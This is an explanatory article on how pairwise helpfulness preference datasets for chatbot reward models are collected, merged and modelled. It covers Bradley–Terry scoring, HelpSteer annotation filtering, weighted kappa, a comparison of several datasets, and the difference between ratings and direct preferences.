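# Pairwise helpfulness preference datasets for chatbots, and how to model annotators who disagree

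## What is a helpfulness preference dataset, and how does a reward model learn from it?

A pairwise helpfulness preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two chatbot responses and a record of which response people found more helpful. Developers use such data mainly to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to predict how good people would find that response. They then use this number to train the chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant models made it widely known in 2022.

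The people who judge the responses are called annotators, though some datasets use AI models instead. Annotators often disagree about which response is better, but an ordinary reward model combines all their judgments into a single score for each response.

### One record

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. The annotator then picks one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and writes a short reason. A seventh option covers pairs in which neither response is valid. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look hard at small differences. Three to five annotators judge each pair independently.

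Here is what a record might look like. The prompt and responses come from the guidelines those annotators received, but the four annotators' judgments are invented for illustration.

*Prompt:* describe photosynthesis, and explain how light intensity affects it and how plants have adapted.

*Response 1:* a structured answer with two numbered stages, bullet points on low and high light, and a closing paragraph on adaptations.

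*Response 2:* three plain paragraphs covering much the same ground in about half the words.

| Annotator | Helpfulness of Response 1 | Helpfulness of Response 2 | Verdict | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Response 1 slightly better | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Response 1 slightly better | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Response 1 better | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Response 2 slightly better | +1 |

The prompt and its two responses form a comparison. Each verdict is a preference label. Its sign gives the direction, negative for Response 1 and positive for Response 2, and its size, from 1 to 3, is the preference strength. The helpfulness figures are ratings, and each belongs to a single response. Preference labels and ratings are supposed to be roughly consistent. The guidelines for a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), tie "slightly better" to a gap of at most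 one point in helpfulness, "better" to one or two points, and "much better" to two or more. Collecting both is useful because an annotator can rate two responses equally and still prefer one, as Annotator 1 does.

Annotator 4 is outvoted but has not obviously made a mistake. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators should use "slightly better" only for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference, and should choose the shorter response if the two are otherwise tied.

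### Why ask people to compare?

For some tasks, a program can judge the response by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that no such check exists for an engaging story, where people care about creativity, pace and plot. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert sets two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. There is no right answer, though most readers will have a view.

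Collecting people's judgments of chatbot responses is faster and less expensive than having people write ideal responses for the chatbot to imitate, because judging is much easier than writing. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, says a core reason the method works is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they couldn't write the good one themselves.

A preference label is only relative. It records that an annotator chose one response over a particular alternative, and both may be wrong. One person's label also doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is the better one. In one comparison from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), the prompt is a request for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. The annotator rejected a response that suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and chose one that includes the remark that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise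 is its use as a weapon.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model outputs a score, but preference labels don't contain scores. The usual way to relate scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Scores can be any real number, including negative ones, so the first step is to make them positive by exponentiating. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then A's share of the total:

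$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 0 and 1 at the two ends. Equal scores mean a coin flip. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to certainty.

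The formula uses only the difference between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons therefore cannot determine the scores themselves, because adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The same is true if a different constant is added for each prompt, so a score of 1.2 on a question about photosynthesis need not mean the same level of quality as a 1.2 on a request for a poem.

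To build the reward model, developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, for instance, the new layer would take the 4,096 numbers with which the model represents the prompt and response, and return a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights, and normally the rest of the model too, so as to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns that goal into a loss to minimise, one term per label:

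$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives Response 1 in the photosynthesis record a score of 1.2 and Response 2 a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers Response 1 is $\sigma(1.0) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. For an annotator who chose Response 1, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ (natural logarithm). For annotator 4, who chose Response 2, the probability of the observed label is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

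Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The change is larger for labels the model considered less probable, because the slope of the loss is one minus the label's predicted probability. The slope is 0.27 for annotators 1 to 3 and 0.73 for annotator 4. A label that the model already predicts with confidence changes the scores almost not at all.

This loss uses only the direction of each preference, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. Lambert notes that researchers who collect preferences on fine-grained scales often reduce them to chosen and rejected before training. Some variants of the loss do use preference strength, and some reward models learn directly from ratings.

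### What the formula assumes about annotators

A second derivation of the same formula makes its assumption about people easier to see. It assumes that every annotator perceives the true difference in quality, $r_A - r_B$, plus a random error, and picks A whenever the sum is above zero. If the errors follow the logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal), the probability of picking A is exactly $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$.

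So under this model, all annotators share one scoring function, $r$, which takes the prompt and the response as inputs but not the annotator. Their judgments differ only by noise, which is equally large for every annotator and every prompt.

The photosynthesis record has a three-to-one split. If training uses all four labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.75, which means a score difference of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Two different populations could produce this split. In one, everybody mildly favours Response 1 but picks the other response by mistake a quarter of the time. In the other, three quarters of people firmly want the detailed answer and one quarter firmly want the short one. Both lead to the same fitted scores, so the trained reward model can't be used to distinguish them. That would require knowing who gave which label, or asking the same people again.

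Researchers have occasionally tested whether people repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68% of cases. The sample is small and the comparisons concerned how chatbots use remembered facts about a user, but the result suggests that a single person's choices are substantially noisy, and to that extent it supports the Bradley–Terry model.

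Disagreement between people is not necessarily noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined comparisons on which annotators had clearly split and traced most of the splits to matters such as length, format or an ambiguous prompt, where each side had a sensible reason. In the lecture on preferences, Lambert makes the broader complaint that one number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the annotator's culture and even the interface. A single score also forces preferences into a consistent order, so no assignment of scores can reproduce a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

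### Putting the reward model to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection. The chatbot generates $n$ responses to a prompt, say 16, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring response. This doesn't change the chatbot, but each answer takes 16 times as much text generation, plus the scoring.

Reinforcement learning moves that cost into training. The chatbot model is here called the policy, the field's term for whatever chooses the actions; given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$. Training changes those probabilities so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Liu and colleagues write the goal as

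$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \tau \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, averaged over prompts, for drifting from a reference policy, usually the chatbot before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training can push the policy toward odd responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

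The HelpSteer3-Preference experiments used this procedure with a variant of REINFORCE called "leave one out". The policy generated four responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the average score of the other three responses from each response's score, then raises the probability of responses with a positive difference and lowers the probability of the rest. The subtraction cancels any constant that the reward model adds for a particular prompt, so the missing zero point does not matter here. It does not matter for best-of-$n$ either, because best-of-$n$ only compares responses to the same prompt. With a reward model trained on the English part of the data, Wang and colleagues raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0.

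### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Researchers usually test a reward model by its preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the human-preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on two datasets of mostly real user requests and found accuracies of about 66% and 68%.

Those figures look poor because the researchers tested against every annotator's label. On the photosynthesis record, a reward model that ranks Response 1 higher matches three of the four labels, and no ranking can do better than 75%. The same model would score 100% if it were tested only against the majority's choice.

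High accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Lambert calls accuracy on reward-model benchmarks a "proxy for a proxy", and the HelpSteer3-Preference results give this some support. A reward model trained on the multilingual data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a set of test comparisons, while an older reward model scored 70.7%. Yet the policy trained with the older model scored higher on Arena Hard, 80.7 to 69.8. The two policies were trained on different prompts, which may explain part of the reversal.

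Agreement between annotators needs a measure of its own. Counting how often two people give the same label has two faults: some matches happen by chance, and a near miss counts as heavily as a flat contradiction. Weighted kappa corrects for both. In the quadratic version that the HelpSteer papers use, it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the paired labels}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

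The chance figure comes from pairing every label from the first annotator with every label from the second, regardless of which comparison each belongs to. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose three annotators label the same four comparisons:

| Annotator | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Comparison 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
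| B | −2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| C | +2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

B and C each match A on three of the four comparisons. B's one disagreement with A is over which response is "slightly better", a gap of 2. The squared gaps are 0, 4, 0 and 0, which average 1. The average expected by chance is 5, so kappa is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. C's one disagreement goes from −2 to +2, a gap of 4, so the squared gaps average 4. The average expected by chance is again 5, so kappa is $1 - 4/5 = 0.2$.

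Real annotators tend to score closer to the lower figure. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 and 0.389 for the two datasets just mentioned. The raw labels in HelpSteer2-Preference gave 0.489. This rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues discarded outlying labels and removed comparisons on which annotators were widely scattered or evenly balanced. A published kappa is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers computed it before or after such cleaning.

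## How are the datasets collected, and how do several labels become one?

Before annotation begins, a dataset's builders choose the prompts, the chatbots that answer them, the annotators and the instructions the annotators follow. If several annotators judge each comparison, the builders also decide how to merge the labels. HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, is a good example because its builders describe all these steps and publish many of the individual labels.

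### Prompts and responses

The prompts come from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. ShareGPT holds about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. WildChat holds about a million, the latest from April 2024. Wang and colleagues took coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT. They took general and STEM prompts from WildChat, partly to avoid overlap with HelpSteer2-Preference.

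Two different models answered each prompt. The researchers drew them from a pool of 17 models, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, that were popular in August 2024 and whose licences allow commercial use. Many prompts come partway through a conversation with ChatGPT. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with new ones from their pool, which occasionally makes the conversation read oddly. They checked about a hundred of these conversations and judged the problem rare. Annotators judged only the final reply.

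Annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown, so those responses limit what a dataset can record. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among responses to everyday requests. The researchers had picked the responses to lean toward traditional or secular values, or toward security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 chatbots. The answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a chatbot wrote four responses in the ordinary way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

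A dataset built from such sets will contain little evidence that anyone prefers traditional answers, even if its builders recruit annotators carefully. Zhang and colleagues raised the 15% to 60% just by asking a model for four responses that represent diverse values. They used this method to build their dataset, Community Alignment.

Drawing responses from many models also adds variety, but a reward model can then learn to favour the style of certain models instead of judging helpfulness. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM, which has responses from 21 models. The strongest predictor of whether a reward model got a comparison right was which model had written each response. The reward models had apparently learned to recognise the style of popular chatbots, and they did badly when an annotator preferred a less popular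 one. HelpSteer3-Preference also pairs responses from different models, so it may have the same weakness.

Lambert also argues that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model family has its own writing style. Developers who download a public dataset of ready-made responses lose this advantage.

### Annotators and instructions

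NVIDIA hired annotators through Scale AI for the general, STEM and code comparisons, and through the translation company Translated for the multilingual ones. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed software engineering experience, and multilingual annotators needed to be fluent in the language. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, but about 85% of annotators on the general comparisons were in the United States, Britain or Canada.

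Annotators judged each comparison the same way as for HelpSteer2-Preference and gave their reasons in 10 to 50 words. They could look up facts with a search engine, but Wang and colleagues banned them from using language models.

The labels reflect what annotators are told to look for. The guidelines for code asked them to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the program works. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, a benchmark on which only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on style explains the poor result. If so, these labels record which answer a working programmer would rather receive, which is not always the one with the correct program.

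The company that hires the annotators may also affect the labels. Merged labels from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" on either side, while those from Translated's cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts, which are older, may have been easier, so that the two responses differed less. Either way, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing throughout the dataset.

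### How other datasets differ

The table compares HelpSteer3-Preference with seven other sources of preference data. Zhang and colleagues compiled the figures for HH-RLHF and PRISM. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes MultiPref, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the data behind the Skywork reward models. The Chatbot Arena figure covers one collection of votes, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*.

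| Dataset | Released | Size | Prompts | Who judged | Labels per comparison | Individual labels and identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | 169,352 comparisons | Annotators' own | 115 people | 1 | No identities |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | About 64,000 prompts, four responses each | Existing collections | GPT-4 | 1 | One AI annotator |
| Chatbot Arena | Running since 2023 | 128,287 votes | Visitors' own | Visitors to the site | 1 | Single votes |
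| PRISM | 2024 | 27,172 choices | Annotators' own | 1,500 people | 1 | Both, with demographic details |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,461 comparisons | Mostly real user requests | 227 people | 4 | Four labels from 227 distinct annotators |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | ShareGPT, WildChat | Over 6,400 people | 3–5 | Up to three labels, no identities |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 40 million comparisons, 26 million kept | Over 40 public sources | People for a small part, AI for the rest | 1 after merging | Release consists of reward models |
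| Community Alignment | 2025 | 233,319 choices | Researchers' and annotators' own | 3,603 people | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | Both, with demographic details |

A dataset can contain more comparisons than its annotators made decisions. In Community Alignment, an annotator picks the best of four responses, and each pick yields three comparisons, one between the winner and each loser. Verhoeven and colleagues turned 45,800 picks into 137,000 comparisons. The full dataset records 233,319 picks, which would yield about 700,000 comparisons by the same method.

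The number of people behind the labels varies even more. HelpSteer3-Preference averages 20 to 30 labels per person. HH-RLHF's 115 annotators averaged about 1,470 each, so the dataset largely reflects their habits. It contains no demographic information, as *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) points out, so nobody can check whether one group's preferences dominate. The annotators chatted with a model and chose between two replies on an eight-step scale. Anthropic reduced these ratings to chosen and rejected before training.

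The most important features of a dataset for studying disagreement are whether several people judge the same comparison, which shows whether they disagree about it, and whether researchers can tell which labels each annotator gave, which shows whether that person consistently favours, say, short answers. HelpSteer3-Preference allows only the first kind of analysis. In PRISM, half of the annotators made 19 or more choices, but no two people judged the same comparison, so it allows only the second.

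Community Alignment supports both, at least on the 2,582 prompts that ten or more annotators judged, and half of its annotators made 67 or more choices. HelpSteer2-Preference and MultiPref already had several annotators per comparison, though fewer than ten, so Zhang and colleagues are not quite right to call Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts.

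In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judge every comparison, so researchers can compare the two groups on the same material. The even number of annotators makes it harder to combine their labels into one. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the majority label is a tie on 26% of comparisons.

How annotators are recruited can affect a dataset in ways that later users do not expect. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did much worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. They didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed, so the researchers could not fully explain the gap.

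Several new datasets appeared in 2026, but none replaces these. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) is by far the largest human collection, with 1.3 million preference labels, all on long answers to questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has only 821 judgments, from 87 people, about how chatbots use what they remember, on a five-step scale that includes "about the same". Lambert judged in 2026 that no open model came with both its human preference data and a full account of how the developers collected it. He named the HelpSteer series as the largest recent human preference data released with models.

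### Turning several labels into one

HelpSteer3-Preference takes its merging procedure from HelpSteer2-Preference. After setting aside the "neither response is valid" cases, the builders do the following:

1. Keep the three labels that are closest to one another.
2. Drop the comparison if those three labels span more than two points.
3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Leave the comparison out of training if the result is zero.

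The photosynthesis record in the previous section had the labels −1, −1, −2 and +1. The closest three are −1, −1 and −2, so Annotator 4's +1 is dropped. The remaining three average −1.33, which rounds to −1, so the comparison enters training as "Response 1 slightly better".

Suppose only three people label a comparison, and they choose −1, −1 and +1. The labels span two points, so the comparison passes step 2. Their average is −0.33, which rounds to zero, so step 4 removes the comparison. A majority vote would have chosen Response 1.

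Annotators could not choose zero because the form has no tie option, but merging their labels can produce a zero, which is in effect a tie. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the comparisons that passed step 2 had a merged score of zero.

With the labels −3, −1, +2 and +3, two annotators favour each response. The closest three labels are −1, +2 and +3, which span four points, so the comparison fails step 2. Without that step, the average of these three labels, 1.33, would have produced a label that no annotator chose, "Response 2 slightly better".

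A fifth annotator would keep this comparison in the dataset and also decide its outcome, even though the other four labels stay the same. If the fifth label is +1, the closest three are +1, +2 and +3, and the merged label is +2, meaning "Response 2 is better". If it is −2, the closest three are −3, −2 and −1, and the merged label is −2, meaning "Response 1 is better".

A comparison with five valid labels always passes step 2, because at least three of the five must favour the same response, and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart. HelpSteer2 brought in extra annotators when the first three disagreed, so their disagreement could help a comparison pass a filter meant to remove disagreement.

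In HelpSteer2-Preference, step 2 removed 10% of comparisons and step 4 removed 22% of the rest, leaving 7,118, or about 70% of the original. HelpSteer3-Preference includes the zeros, but Wang and colleagues did not train on them. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which loads the dataset for training, enters Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected response when the label is zero. The two scores are then always equal, so the comparison contributes nothing to learning.

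Even a comparison that is kept in the dataset can hide some disagreement. *HelpSteer 3*, NVIDIA's page documenting the published data, includes a record about a JavaScript program for scrambling text. Its three labels, −1, −3 and −2, merge to −2. One annotator wrote that Response 1 "accurately and thoroughly followed the instruction", while another wrote that it "needs some improvements". They agreed that Response 1 was better but apparently disagreed about whether it did what was asked.

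### Why filtering raises agreement

HelpSteer2-Preference's weighted kappa rises from 0.489 to 0.878, with most of the increase coming from the first two steps, which bring it to 0.843. Wang and colleagues describe 0.878 as strong agreement, but the procedure removes comparisons because annotators disagreed on them, so agreement on the rest has to go up.

On every comparison left for training, all of the retained annotators chose the same response. If the three retained labels fall on both sides, they span at least two points, the distance from −1 to +1, and step 2 removes anything wider. The only mixed sets that pass step 2 are therefore −1, −1, +1 and −1, +1, +1. Both round to zero, so step 4 removes them. The retained annotators can differ only over how much better the chosen response is, and this is the only reason kappa stays below 1.

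The filtering procedure can produce a high kappa even from random labels. Suppose three annotators each pick one of the six verdicts by rolling a die. Their raw kappa is zero. All three land on the same side a quarter of the time, and those comparisons are kept. In the kept comparisons, the average squared gap between two annotators is 4/3, because each strength is still a random number from 1 to 3. The gap expected by chance, across labels from −3 to +3, is 28/3. Kappa after filtering is therefore $1 - \frac{4/3}{28/3} = 1 - \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.86$.

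| | Raw kappa | After step 2 | After step 4 | Comparisons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 | About 70% |
| Three dice | 0 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 25% |

The result doesn't depend much on the dice being fair. If "slightly better", "better" and "much better" come up in the ratio 3:2:1, the final kappa is still 0.83.

NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not guessing. Their raw kappa was well above zero, and far more of their comparisons survived than if they had been guessing, though some had four or five labels, which makes survival easier. The final kappa is not good evidence of this, because it would be much the same if they had been guessing.

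Final agreement figures are also hard to compare between datasets. Wang and colleagues list a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference alongside 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but only the HelpSteer3 figure includes comparisons whose merged label is zero. The HelpSteer2 figure that includes them seems to be 0.843.

Kappa also rises when annotators give stronger verdicts. It compares the squared gap between annotators with the squared gap expected by chance, which is roughly twice the variance of the labels. The gap expected by chance is therefore larger in a dataset full of "much better" verdicts. Within HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa is 0.896 for the general comparisons and 0.857 for the multilingual ones. Combined with the published standard deviations of the merged labels (2.04 and 1.70), these values put the average squared gap between two annotators at 0.8 to 0.9 in both cases. This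 rough calculation suggests that Translated's annotators agreed about as closely as Scale AI's did, and that their kappa is lower mainly because their verdicts were milder.

### Why filter at all?

Wang and colleagues argue that if three labels are still far apart after outliers are removed, nobody can say with confidence which response people prefer. An average near zero also indicates low confidence, and training on it may add noise. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, they add that a wide spread suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important.

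They also had reason to worry about noisy labels. They looked at earlier results on Chat-Hard, a set of comparisons between a good response and a very good one. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF or the first HelpSteer dataset had scored at most 60%, while a model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings had scored above 80%. The dataset therefore matters a lot, but filtering may not explain the gap, since the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators.

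The case for dropping mild splits such as −1, −1, +1 is fairly good. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people who judged the same comparison twice were less consistent when they had originally said "slightly better", and it used only the "much better" comparisons to test its models. If people don't reliably repeat their own slight preferences, a two-to-one split between slight preferences is weak evidence of which response is better.

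In a strong split, two annotators rate opposite responses "much better", and neither seems unsure. The merging procedure treats these cases as unusable whatever the cause, but a subjective task and a missed error call for opposite treatment. An annotator who overlooked a false statement should be corrected, while one who prefers shorter answers has given useful information about a real group of users.

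Dataset builders can remove careless work without checking whether annotators agree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments because responses were incomplete or annotators failed attention checks or behaved abnormally. Such checks catch people who click at random but keep careful readers who disagree with everyone else. They don't catch attentive annotators who get a fact wrong, but comparing several labels can help with that.

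### Human or AI annotators?

UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 as its annotator, so it has no labels from different people to merge. GPT-4 rates each response separately, and researchers commonly build comparisons by pairing the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also has an LLM judge rate responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. It uses a judge to make experiments easy to scale and repeat, and says it does not aim to fully replace human preferences.

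The strongest argument for AI annotators is cost. Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, costs about $500,000, and warns that developers may have to throw out much of the early data. Community Alignment paid its annotators between $28 and $90 an hour. At $28 an hour and an optimistic one minute per comparison, a single human label for each of the 26 million comparisons that Skywork-Reward-V2 kept would cost about $12 million in wages alone. Lambert reports that many new teams skip human data for reasons like these.

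The evidence on quality is mixed. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4's own accuracy limits any dataset it labels. It scores 86.0% on RewardBench, where the best reward models score above 95%. GPT-4 trails them even though, as Wang and colleagues also note, it helped determine some of the benchmark's right answers, which ought to work in its favour.

However, the care that goes into labelling probably matters more than whether a person or a model does it. Llama-2-7B models trained on HH-RLHF, which people labelled, and on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, both did little better than chance on Chat-Hard. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used an independent reward model to check the chosen responses in UltraFeedback and the first HelpSteer dataset, which people labelled. The reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the choices in each dataset. The rate of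 disagreement is not an error rate, because the reward model may be wrong in many of those cases, but it gives no sign that the human labels were cleaner.

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the most ambitious attempt to combine the two. Liu and colleagues had people check a small set of comparisons under a strict protocol. Unlike NVIDIA's annotators, they could consult language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. The researchers then repeated the following cycle eight times:

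- They trained a reward model on AI-labelled comparisons and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
- Where it went wrong, they looked for up to eight similar comparisons in a pool of unchecked data. Where it was right with 90% confidence, they looked for only one.
- Several language models labelled the new comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, and the researchers merged their answers.

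This produced about a million comparisons. No people were involved in the remaining tens of millions. If the reward model was already confident in an existing label, the comparison stayed in the dataset without another check.

A Skywork reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2% across seven benchmarks, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Liu and colleagues also tested versions of the pipeline with parts removed, and concluded that the human labels and the annotation protocol both contributed. Like the HelpSteer filters, the last stage makes an unusual but sincere preference less likely to get through unchanged, because it favours comparisons whose labels a model already predicts.

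Each kind of annotator also has its own biases. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, so its labels can pass on its style. LLM judges are also sensitive to the order of the responses, and Wang and colleagues cite position bias rates between 25% and 75%. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 41.6% of the merged human labels favoured the second response and 36.5% favoured the first. This gap is not strictly comparable with the LLM rates, and it may exist only because stronger models happened to write more of the second responses. Order effects are easy to reduce by randomising the order, as Liu and colleagues did for their LLM judges.

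Length bias is harder to deal with because both people and models have it. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery among the biases in human preference data. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports that LLM judges are also biased by length and position, and that small adversarial changes to an answer can mislead them. Simple linear models based on nine aspects of answer quality predicted the dataset's human labels as well as the best LLM judges did.

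AI annotators also don't show how many people would have preferred the rejected response, and making them more accurate wouldn't fix this. UltraFeedback, for example, has in effect a single annotator. Running its judge again or adding other models would only show how consistent the models are.

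## Do ratings and preferences measure the same thing?

UltraFeedback contains ratings but no direct preferences. Researchers who build comparisons from it assume that the annotator would have preferred whichever response it rated higher. This assumption is reasonable for human annotators, but it sometimes fails. In the two studies that allow the calculation, ratings and preferences favored different responses in 12% of comparisons in one study and 14% in the other. In another 28% and 45%, respectively, one format produced a winner and the other a tie.

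### Turning ratings into preferences

The conversion is a subtraction. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the ratings of the two responses, then

$$d = a_2 - a_1$$

A negative $d$ counts as a preference for Response 1 and a positive $d$ as a preference for Response 2. The size of $d$ is used as the strength of the preference. In the photosynthesis record, the four annotators' ratings give $d$ values of 0, −1, −2 and +1, while their preference labels were −1, −1, −2 and +1. The two match for three annotators, but Annotator 1's slight preference for Response 1 becomes a tie.

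Ties are common because rating scales are coarse. If annotators give a 4 half the time and a 3 or a 5 a quarter of the time each, two unrelated responses will tie on 37.5% of comparisons. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) analyzes a simple case in which all annotators agree on the true order of $n$ items but can only rate each item positive or negative, and each annotator has their own threshold for what counts as positive. An annotator separates two items only if that threshold falls between them. A nearly perfect ranking then takes on the order of $n^2$ annotators, while sorting by direct comparison takes about $n \log n$ comparisons. For 100 items, that is on the order of 10,000 annotators against several hundred comparisons, ignoring constant factors. However, the model also assumes that anyone can tell which of two items is better, however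 close they are, which is doubtful for chatbot responses.

Annotators also use the scale differently. *Two Emojis of Difference*, a 2026 study of benchmarks for emotional text in several languages, had three annotators whose average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Subtracting one response's rating from the other's removes the effect of leniency if the same person rates both, since a lenient annotator's 5 and 4 give the same difference as a strict annotator's 3 and 2. If different people rate them, a lenient annotator's 4 for the worse response can be higher than a strict annotator's 3 for the better one. Subtraction also doesn't correct for differences in how widely annotators spread their ratings. One person's 5 and 2 may express the same opinion as another's 4 and 3, but subtraction gives preference strengths of 3 and 1. Some reward models try to correct for each annotator's use of the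 scale.

Converting ratings to preferences also discards their level. A pair rated 5 and 4 and a pair rated 2 and 1 both become a one-point preference, even though both responses in the second pair are poor. Preferences collected directly never contain this information. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably find the chatbot people would like best using only the winner of each comparison. For example, one chatbot might fix a factual error on one prompt while another improves the style on a different prompt, and choosing between them requires knowing how much each improvement is worth. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected 25,000 judgments of what people would pay for better responses.

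### Asking people both ways

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the 1,000 responses one at a time, from 1 to 7. Thirteen other crowdworkers saw the responses in pairs and chose the better one or "equally good/bad", an option that the form told them to use sparingly. Four people judged each item, and the researchers merged three of the four judgments before comparing the formats:

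| | Preferred Response 1 | No preference | Preferred Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated Response 1 higher | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Rated them equal | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Rated Response 2 higher | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

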